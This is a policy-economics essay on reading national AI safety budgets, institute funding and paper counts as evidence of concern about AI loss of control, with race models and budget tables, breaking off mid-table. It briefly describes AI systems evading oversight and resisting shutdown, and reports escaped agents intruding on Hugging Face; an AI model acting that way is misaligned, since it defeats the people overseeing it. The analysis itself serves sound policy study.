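# National spending and research output on AI safety as evidence of concern about loss of control

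## Why look at spending and papers at all

Government spending on artificial intelligence (AI) safety and a country's output of safety research are two indirect measures of how much a state worries that advanced AI could escape human control. Analysts use them because the direct measure, what officials say, is less reliable, since officials can easily claim to be worried when they are not. A rival government has to decide whether to believe such a claim, and repeating it does not make it more credible.

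The United States and China are the two governments that matter most here. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Trump saying both that the technology needs watching and that nobody should stifle it.

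Neither the United States nor China has shown much readiness to take the other at its word. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the talk to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. McGuire makes the opposite charge in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that Beijing wants safety talks because they might give it access to the technology it needs to catch up. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump giving a similar reason for refusing to slow down: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Sullivan and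 McGuire both worked on this policy under Biden, and McGuire is arguing for tighter export controls, so their accounts are better evidence of mutual distrust than of what Beijing believes.

### What depends on being believed

A simple model shows why the distrust matters. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller if the race is worth running. If one country accelerates alone, the cautious country's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which represents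 catastrophe, including loss of control. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If c is 3, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. But however large c is, accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries then suffer the loss c anyway and a country that holds back only lowers its chance of winning.

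Even a very frightened state will race if it expects its rival to race, and it will expect that if it thinks the rival puts the cost at 1 rather than 3. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Without that assumption, each government's guess about the other's fear matters as much as its own fear. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks and for ways a country can credibly signal that it is cooperating.

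Fear of losing control of AI can harm a state if its rival does not share it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a contest between states over superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, each state races or pauses, and one may be ahead. The winner has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. The harm from an uncontrolled system, C, is measured in units of the value of a safe win, and the model yields thresholds of C above which each state prefers to pause.

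If the prize is winner-takes-all, uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on the paper's scale) and the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, the formulas give two thresholds for C. The leader pauses once C passes about 1.4, even against a racing rival. The laggard keeps racing until C passes about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those two values the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

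That result does not require one state to be more afraid than the other, since both have the same C. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, but each threshold concerns one state's own payoff, so the extension is short. If the two states are level, one that puts C at 10 will pause whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts C at 1 will race past it. If the worried state puts C at 5 instead, it will pause only if it expects the other to pause too, so the unworried state gains by pretending to be worried. A state that hears its rival declare fear therefore has to allow for the possibility that the rival is pretending.

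Theorists disagree about whether fear restrains anyone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. By contrast, in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's choice to delay or deploy, and a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If that is right, a frightened government may still race, so a rival cannot judge its fear well by how fast it builds AI and has to look for some other sign.

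A government that wants to deter a rival's superintelligence project by warning how far it would go to stop it needs the rival to believe its alarm is real, just as it would when negotiating an agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that rational states would see such a project as an existential threat that calls for military intervention.

### What the fear is about

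The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" more narrowly than the phrase suggests, for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on this scientific review. The first edition (2025) used the slightly looser wording "no clear path to regaining control".

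Loss of control in this sense requires three things. The system needs the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It needs a tendency to use them that way. And somebody has to deploy it with the access and permissions to do damage. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer meets none of these conditions. Even a real escape may not meet the definition. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents intruded on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. If a developer can still shut such agents down without unacceptable harm or expense, the incident is serious but isn't a loss of control.

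Most of what governments do about AI concerns harms other than loss of control. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, with loss of control under malfunctions. Malicious use covers scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, where a person controls the system and intends the harm. The 2026 edition of their report leaves out bias, privacy and copyright because they narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A hiring tool that discriminates against some applicants does harm while remaining entirely under its owner's control. Research on it may well count as AI safety research, a label that some people apply to all work on robustness, fairness and security and others reserve for work on making systems pursue what their developers intend.

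The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. People could also lose control passively, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they no longer have control even though no system resists them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts this as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their section on loss of control and discuss something similar under human autonomy. A study of why doctors defer to diagnostic software could therefore count as research on loss of control under the first definition but not the second.

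The likelihood of loss of control is still disputed, which is part of the reason for looking at budgets. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They describe experts as divided between those who find the scenarios implausible and those who take human extinction seriously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the experiments and rates the plausibility they support as weak. It attributes this to immature evaluation methods, not to any finding that the risk is low. If the evidence were overwhelming, a rival could assume that any competent government shared the fear, but with the current evidence a well-informed government could honestly believe either that the danger is real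 or that it is implausible.

### From words to resources

Stated concern is what a government says about a risk in speeches, declarations and policy documents. Revealed concern is the level of worry an observer infers from how the government uses its resources. The idea resembles what economists call revealed preference, where a shopper's purchases are better evidence of taste than answers to a questionnaire.

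CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals in AI as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. A public promise can therefore count if breaking it would embarrass the government that made it. The centre also lists large investments in facilities for testing AI, which the government pays for at the start.

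Roussel and colleagues already use this kind of evidence. To argue that states see the cost of losing control as rising, they cite expert letters, opinion polls and a series of government actions. The United States issued an executive order in October 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park the following month. Britain and the United States then set up safety institutes, and in May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the perceived cost is a "concrete driver of state policy".

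When a government signs a declaration on AI safety, it is only making a statement. Founding an institute is closer to an action, since an institute needs staff and money, but the founding alone doesn't show how much money it has or whether its staff work on loss of control. The same government may also be spending far more to make AI faster and more capable. An observer therefore needs figures on spending and research output to better judge how concerned a government is about loss of control.

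Three kinds are in use, along with a ratio that analysts build from them.

| Figure | What it records | Who makes the choices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | Money that a state makes available or spends for research and testing on AI safety | Ministers, legislators, public funding agencies |
| AI safety institutes | State-backed bodies that test advanced AI or fund research on its safety, and their size | Ministers and agency heads |
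| Paper counts | Publications on AI safety by authors who work in a given country | Researchers, their employers and whoever funds them |
| Safety's share of AI investment | Spending on safety divided by all spending on AI | Governments in part; firms and investors for much of the rest |

Bengio and colleagues put AI developers' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars, and almost any safety budget will look small beside that. By one much-cited count, safety makes up about 2% of AI papers.

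Most misreadings of the table begin with its last column. "China publishes" or "America publishes" is shorthand for thousands of separate decisions, few of them made by a government. For example, RAND's own centre initiated the RAND study and paid for it out of operating income and gifts, including philanthropic gifts from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview and others. The study is evidence that some American donors and analysts are worried about AI, but a database would credit it to the United States, and a reader might take it as a small sign of official worry. Companies also publish papers, and CSET warns that their motives and incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered.

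Public funding for a paper doesn't prove that a government is concerned about losing control of AI either. Roussel and colleagues had a grant from the Research Foundation Flanders, which funds science in one region of Belgium. Roussel's co-authors work at universities in Belgium, Germany and California, so a count by country has to split the paper among three countries or count it three times. A research council that funds a project on superintelligence may also have judged only that the proposal was good, and its government may have no view on whether AI will escape control.

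A country can also spend public money on AI safety without adding to its paper count. This happens when a state institute tests an unreleased model, perhaps for loss-of-control risks, and reports its findings privately to the developer.

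## When a budget reveals a belief, and when it does not

Revealed preference dates from 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, which nobody could measure. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. The theory assumes only that she is consistent, meaning that she does not later buy the other basket when she could still afford the first. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency condition gives the same predictions about demand as the older theory of utility, and how Afriat showed in 1967 how to build a utility function from a finite list of observed choices.

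The method can fail when people are wrong about what they are choosing. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict her later food choices badly. Her choice depends on both her tastes and her beliefs, and an observer who doesn't know one of them can't work out the other. Models of shoppers usually avoid this problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying, which is reasonable enough for groceries.

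Economists usually take people's beliefs as given and infer their preferences from their choices. An analyst who wants to learn what a government believes from its AI safety budget can't do this, and has to take everything else as given to infer the belief. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, which economists call an identification problem, and recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. That works in household surveys but helps less with a government, since analysts turned to its budget because they doubted what it said.

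Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks economists should abandon revealed preference. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* adds that choices would not reveal preference even if the observer knew the person's beliefs, because choices also depend on whether acting would help. A person can dread something and think it likely, yet do nothing because nothing she could do would help.

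### A state deciding what to spend

A small model shows how much this matters for safety budgets. Suppose a state thinks that AI will cause a catastrophe with probability p, and that the catastrophe would cost it L, measured in billions of dollars. It can spend s on safety research. The rest of the world spends S, and everyone can use all the results. The number k measures how well research works, so that a higher k means each extra billion removes a larger share of the remaining risk. The state picks s to make the sum of its expected loss and its own spending as small as possible:

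p·L·exp(−k(s + S)) + s

It should keep spending until the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives pLk·exp(−k(s + S)) = 1, and solving for s gives the best budget:

s* = max(0, ln(pLk)/k − S)

Let L be $10,000bn and S be zero. One state puts p at 10% but has little faith in research, so it puts k at 0.001. It expects to lose $1,000bn, but the first billion dollars of research would cut that by only about 0.1%, or $1bn. Research can therefore do no better than break even, and the state spends nothing. Another state puts p at 0.1% and k at 1. It expects to lose $10bn, and one billion dollars of research would remove 63% of that. Its best budget is about $2.3bn, so it spends more than the first state even though its p is 100 times lower.

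Which state spends more depends on the size of the loss, L. If L were 100 times larger, the frightened state would spend about $4,600bn and the calmer one about $6.9bn. An observer therefore needs to know both L and k to tell which state is more worried.

Better research doesn't always mean a bigger budget either. The state that puts p at 10% spends nothing if k is 0.001, $230bn if k is 0.01, and only $6.9bn if k is 1, because a little research is then enough. Its fear is the same in all three cases. For any given level of fear, spending peaks at pL/e, about 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002) found the same ceiling for spending on information security under broad assumptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents.

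An observer can use that ceiling to work out a minimum for p. If a state spends $1bn purely to avert a loss, it must expect to lose at least $2.7bn, and with L at $10,000bn that means it puts p at 0.027% or more. A large budget can therefore rule out complete indifference, if its purpose really was to avoid catastrophe. But a budget sets no upper limit on p. A small one can't rule out terror, because however frightened a state is, it will spend nothing if k is low enough.

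Comparisons are more informative when the other numbers match. If two states agree on L and k, face the same S and both spend something, the more worried one spends more, and the gap in spending is ln(p₁/p₂)/k. Even then, the size of the gap is hard to interpret because nobody has a good estimate of k, and two competent governments could easily estimate it differently. A gap of $2.3bn means that one state's p is ten times the other's if k is 1, but only about a quarter higher if k is 0.1. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and examines how high it would have to be for a regulator to keep both a limit on risk and a deadline for development.

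### Research that somebody else has paid for

So far S has been zero. Now suppose other countries have already spent $2.3bn and published everything they found. The state with p at 0.1% and k at 1 wanted $2.3bn of research in total. It can now use that research for free, so it spends almost nothing, even though it is as worried as before. In this model, each dollar that others spend replaces a dollar that the state would have spent itself.

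Free-riding also exaggerates differences in concern between states. Suppose two states both put k at 1 and L at $10,000bn, but the first puts p at 0.1% and the second at 0.2%. The first wants $2.3bn of research to exist and the second wants $3bn. In the only stable outcome, the second state pays the whole $3bn and the first pays nothing. Someone comparing their budgets might conclude that the second government is alarmed and the first is unconcerned, when the second is only twice as worried as the first.

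Everyone can use a public good whether or not they pay for it. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's 1954 remark that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" by pretending to want such a good less than he does. A state that hopes others will pay for safety research therefore has a reason to understate its concern, though in a race it may gain by appearing alarmed.

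A government can free-ride only on research that is available to it and that applies to its own situation. It can read a foreign paper on detecting deception in AI systems, but it can't rely on foreign tests of a model that one of its own companies has not released. Free-riding therefore explains low spending on general research better than it explains low spending on tests of domestic models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing would promote secrecy and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. S would then shrink, and a state might have to raise its own budget even if it had not become more worried.

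### What a 1% risk would justify

The best-known attempt to work out what a given belief would imply comes from an economist at Stanford, Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones considers a representative person who divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. As in the model above, the risk falls exponentially with spending, but only part of it can ever go away:

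δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove and α measures how effective the spending is. (Jones also has a term for the size of the population, which he sets to 1.)

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is a half and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending one year's GDP on the problem would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10m, the sort of figure US agencies use when writing safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

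The reasoning behind that enormous sum is simple. If a life is worth $10m, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concedes that the analogy has many limits and that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount.

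The answer moves a good deal when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3 |
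| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Halving either the risk or the value of a life gives spending of 8.3% of GDP. The calculation uses only the product of the two numbers, so an observer who saw a government spend that much could not tell whether it thought the risk was lower or valued its citizens' lives less. As in the simpler model, spending in the table rises and then falls as research becomes more effective. It is 7.2% when research is weak, 15.8% when it is moderately effective and 12.5% when it is very effective.

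Because all these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs called for at least 1%. But in a third of the runs the best budget was zero. By Jones's approximate test, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, counted in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If research were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and a government that put the chance of extinction at 1% would be right to spend nothing.

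*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk entirely, even using Yann LeCun's estimates, which are at the bottom of the range among AI experts. This figure does not account for whether anyone knows how to eliminate the risk.

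Actual spending is far below these levels. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100m on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. One per cent of American GDP is about $300bn. McAleese worked from databases of grants, so he may have missed what companies and governments spend in-house, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

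A small AI safety budget doesn't necessarily mean that a government rejects a 1% existential risk from AI. In *Existential AI risk*, a formal reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) compares US spending on defence against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. On her generous estimate, the country will have spent about $3bn over ten years. She guesses that this halved the risk, cutting the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population in that decade by about 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that comes to roughly $0.75m for each life saved on average, a tenth of the $7.5m that Jones's method would suggest based on the standard value of a life. Chevalier stresses that this is a rough calculation and says that some corrections would raise the figure. But the government spends this little even though the risk from asteroids is well documented, NASA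 has shown that it can deflect one, and only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought the agency should stay out of this work.

With Chevalier's figure, the product in Jones's test falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget at a 1% risk of extinction is zero. So a government that treated AI as the United States treats asteroids could accept Jones's estimate of the danger and still spend nothing on it. Jones's benchmark applies to a government that values the loss from extinction as the sum of individual lives and thinks research works moderately well. A government that spends less than the benchmark may doubt the danger, but it may equally reject one of those other assumptions.

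Chevalier also thinks free-riding may be worse for AI than for asteroids, because AI brings large economic gains straight away. If rich countries fund alignment research, others can use it without paying. If the United States holds back its own AI development, other countries may take the chance to get ahead and raise the risk again.

Other economists question different parts of the calculation. Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented the paper, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down drastically, and that nobody will because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the remedy, k is tiny for research, and a government's fear would show up in how far it was prepared to hold AI back, which no research budget records. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes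 a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A government might think misalignment likely but harm unlikely. A commenter in the forum thread *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, far less than the $10m Jones is willing to pay. That comparison matters for a philanthropist choosing where to give, but it tells us little about what governments believe, because they have never bought lives wherever they are cheapest.

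### Why a frightened state may skimp on safety

In these spending models safety costs only money, but a team in a race may also lose the lead by being safer. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

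Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so this raises its expected payoff by ε·s·e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes disaster more likely if it does, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

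With two teams and μ at 1, maximum enmity leads each team to choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams at maximum enmity, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In each case the teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and their beliefs about the danger stay the same. An observer who saw a team double its safety level might conclude that it had become more afraid, when only its enmity toward its rival had changed.

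In this example, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns its own capability, or if they learn each other's as well. A government might therefore cut back on safety because its spies had told it how close the race was.

Safety in this model means precautions that slow a team down, which are different from a research budget. A state could pay for plenty of safety research and then ignore the results to win. But safety research and speed compete when they need the same scarce researchers and chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar logic to two rival economies that care about relative capability, and concludes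 that if alignment slows capability growth, both will reduce alignment to the minimum they can get away with.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI and that both lose all future profits if there is a disaster. The risk depends on how far the leading system has gone beyond what is safe. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause if they have gone slightly too far, but race if they have gone further. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a government could stop holding back just as the danger increased, without having changed its mind.

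There is some evidence that real people behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Their unsafe choices came from early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind, and the paper concludes that a race can become dangerous even if nobody in it likes taking risks. A laboratory game is very different from a government decision, but the result fits the idea that a frightened government may still race.

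### How far a programme should move an observer

An observer can still learn something from a safety programme by asking how much more likely a government would be to run one if it sincerely feared losing control of AI. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a government has this fear. She thinks a government that has it would set up a large safety programme 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 40% of the time.

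Out of 100 such governments, 30 would be sincere, and 18 of those would set up a programme. Of the 70 that are not sincere, 28 would also set one up. If the observer sees a programme, she should therefore raise her estimate that the government is sincere from 30% to about 39% (18 of 46). If she sees no programme, she should lower it to about 22% (12 of 54).

Suppose a government that fears loss of control has a 60% chance of funding safety research, and a government without that fear has a 40% chance. These percentages are invented, and an observer who knew a particular government well might choose others. With these figures, funding is only weak evidence of fear, because the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. A lack of funding is also only weak evidence against it. A government that sincerely fears loss of control may not fund the research because it thinks the work is hopeless,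 uses what others publish or is too busy racing to develop AI. A government without that fear may fund it for prestige, to strengthen its AI industry or to have something to show voters.

Now suppose that sincere governments take some step 30% of the time and others only 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 10, so seeing the step raises the estimated probability that a government is sincere from 30% to 81%. Not seeing it only lowers the estimate to 24%, since most sincere governments don't take the step either. It would take about six independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 to have the same effect as seeing this step, and budget figures are rarely independent. If a ministry announces a programme and uses the programme's money to fund an institute, which then publishes papers, an analyst who treats all three as separate evidence is counting one decision three times.

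A step has a high ratio if it would make little sense for a government that did not fear losing control of AI, and giving up capability is the clearest case. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among stronger models, safety research and paying customers. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, so any increase for safety must come from one of the other two. In his main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of the risks he assumes, not as forecasts. A government that moved public computing power from training stronger models to research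 on controlling them would be giving up capability that an unworried rival would want to keep.

It is hard to tell whether a government has really given anything up. Computing power is detectable and measurable, as Gan notes, and cloud providers can see whether customers are training models or running them. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and genuine safety research can improve capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists this among the reasons rivals may hesitate to work together on safety. A government that only wanted AI products to follow instructions more reliably might fund much of the same alignment research as one that feared losing control, so a grant for that research has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

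Spending that brings no prestige is also informative. Almost any government might enjoy opening an AI safety institute at an international summit, but fewer would keep paying for slow, unpublicised tests of whether a model tries to evade its overseers, especially after the press lost interest or if a bad result would delay a domestic company's product. However, a foreign observer may never hear about unpublicised work.

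## Budgets of national AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes fund much of the model testing that a government worried about losing control would want, and several governments have published their institutes' budgets. Britain's is by far the largest of those made public. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT allocated the institute £66m for 2025/26. In research plans published in October 2025, it set aside £60m for each of the next four years, or £240m in all (DSIT, 2025).

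According to a footnote to those plans, the money is meant to maintain current operations. The institute's cash budget would have fallen by 9% in 2026/27, and a flat £60m buys a little less each year as prices rise. Over the same period, DSIT planned to more than double the yearly budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, from £184m to £400m. In autumn 2025, then, the British government wanted to keep its institute going but saw no need to expand it.

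A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120m for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, half as much again as the four-year plan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement followed months of growing concern about AI safety, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. An increase within one country is better evidence of rising worry than a gap between two countries, because fewer other things differ. But the worry may not have been about loss of control, since HM Treasury grouped the £120m with measures against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, in a package that also backed British AI companies.

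HM Treasury lists the £120m as a single sum and doesn't specify which years it covers. The institute's budget would rise to £100m a year if it spent the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180m for one year if it spent it all in that year.

Figures for most other countries are older. A 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, titled *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, puts the American institute's budget at $10m for 2024/25, Canada's at C$50m over five years and the European Union AI Office's initial funding at €46.5m. Singapore built its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, which received a set-up grant of S$50m in 2022. According to the survey, it is unknown how much of that remained. Congress largely determines the American budget each year, so the $10m figure does not indicate what the institute, now called the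 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives today. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9m in funding and a start date of early 2026, according to hey.paris, a personal blog.

Budgets are harder to establish for Japan, France, South Korea and India. The Centre for Future Generations marks the Japanese and French budgets as unclear, and left South Korea out of its analysis because it had not yet announced much detail. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) now lists South Korea as having an institute. India announced one in January 2025, to be built around universities and research bodies, but hey.paris does not list India as a member of the international network of institutes.

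The gaps may partly reflect how some of these bodies are organised. Japan put its institute inside an existing agency that promotes information technology. The French evaluation centre in the 2024 survey is a joint effort by Inria (the national institute for computer science) and a measurement and testing laboratory. Bodies like these can borrow staff, offices and computers from their parent organisations, so a government may be paying for a fair amount of testing that has no separate budget line. The missing figures for these four countries are therefore not evidence that they spent nothing.

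### Announced, appropriated and spent

Published budget figures also come from different stages of the budget process. Ministers announce a sum. The legislature then appropriates money, giving the government legal authority to spend it. After the year ends, the accounts record the outturn, which is the amount the government actually spent.

Britain's £240m first appeared in the June 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2bn for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It appeared again that October, divided into four lots of £60m. Adding the two announcements together would give £480m, counting the same money twice. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Treasury announced the extra £120m four days before the Budget, and that the Chancellor announced it again in the Budget.

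Parliament votes on totals much larger than the institute's budget. In the memorandum on its 2026/27 request, DSIT (2026) asks for £15.2bn for capital spending, which includes research, and £918m for day-to-day costs. It lists separate amounts within these totals for the Met Office, the space agency and others, but not for the institute. DSIT also says that allocations may change during the year as ministers redeploy unspent money from other programmes. The department could therefore cut or increase the institute's budget considerably without changing any total that Parliament votes on.

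The totals can also change. Partway through 2025/26, DSIT moved £180m for EU programmes, nearly three times the institute's budget, into later years and transferred a net £65m to other departments. DSIT warns that its research figures are only a guide and may not match actual spending. The £66m for the institute in 2025/26 is therefore a planned figure, and the institute may have spent more or less.

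The US Congress can authorise spending on a programme up to a limit without appropriating that much money. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) describes the $10m as the maximum authorised for 2024/25, whereas the Centre for Future Generations says that the institute received it. If the first description is accurate, the institute may have received less.

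An announcement may not involve new money. The EU took the AI Office's €46.5m from existing budgets. It therefore gave the office priority over another use of the money, but its total spending may not have risen.

Adding grant schemes to an institute's budget might also count some public money twice and some private money as public. The British institute runs a £5m Challenge Fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the larger Alignment Project. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the Alignment Project includes money from OpenAI.

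### Converting the figures

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the institutes' budgets in September 2024. It converted the announced totals into dollars and looked up how many years each was meant to last, assuming five years for the EU, which had not specified a period. It found that the United States had announced the smallest total of any country with a published figure, and that the American budget was "middling at best" even as a yearly sum. The group wanted Congress to provide more money, but it stated its assumptions, and its point about comparing yearly sums still holds.

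The table below repeats the exercise with newer figures for Britain and Australia. It again assumes five years for the EU, and also assumes five for Singapore and four for Australia. It values the pound at $1.34 and S$1.71, the rates implied when Hürriyet Daily News and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120m in October 2026. The other exchange rates are rounded assumptions: $0.72 for the Canadian dollar, $0.66 for the Australian dollar and $1.17 for the euro.

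GDP and population are also rounded. The figures used are £3tn and 70m people for Britain, $30tn and 340m for the United States, C$3.2tn and 41m for Canada, A$2.8tn and 28m for Australia, S$750bn and 6m for Singapore, and €18tn and 450m for the EU. Canada's C$50m over five years, for example, comes to C$10m a year, or $7.2m. That is about 18 US cents per person and C$3.10 per C$1m of GDP.

| Institute | Money and period | Total, $m | Per year, $m | Per million of GDP | Per head, $ |
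|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m over four years | 322 | 80 | 20 | 1.15 |
| UK with the extra £120m | Extra spread over three years from 2027/28 | 482 | 134 from 2027/28 | 33 | 1.91 |
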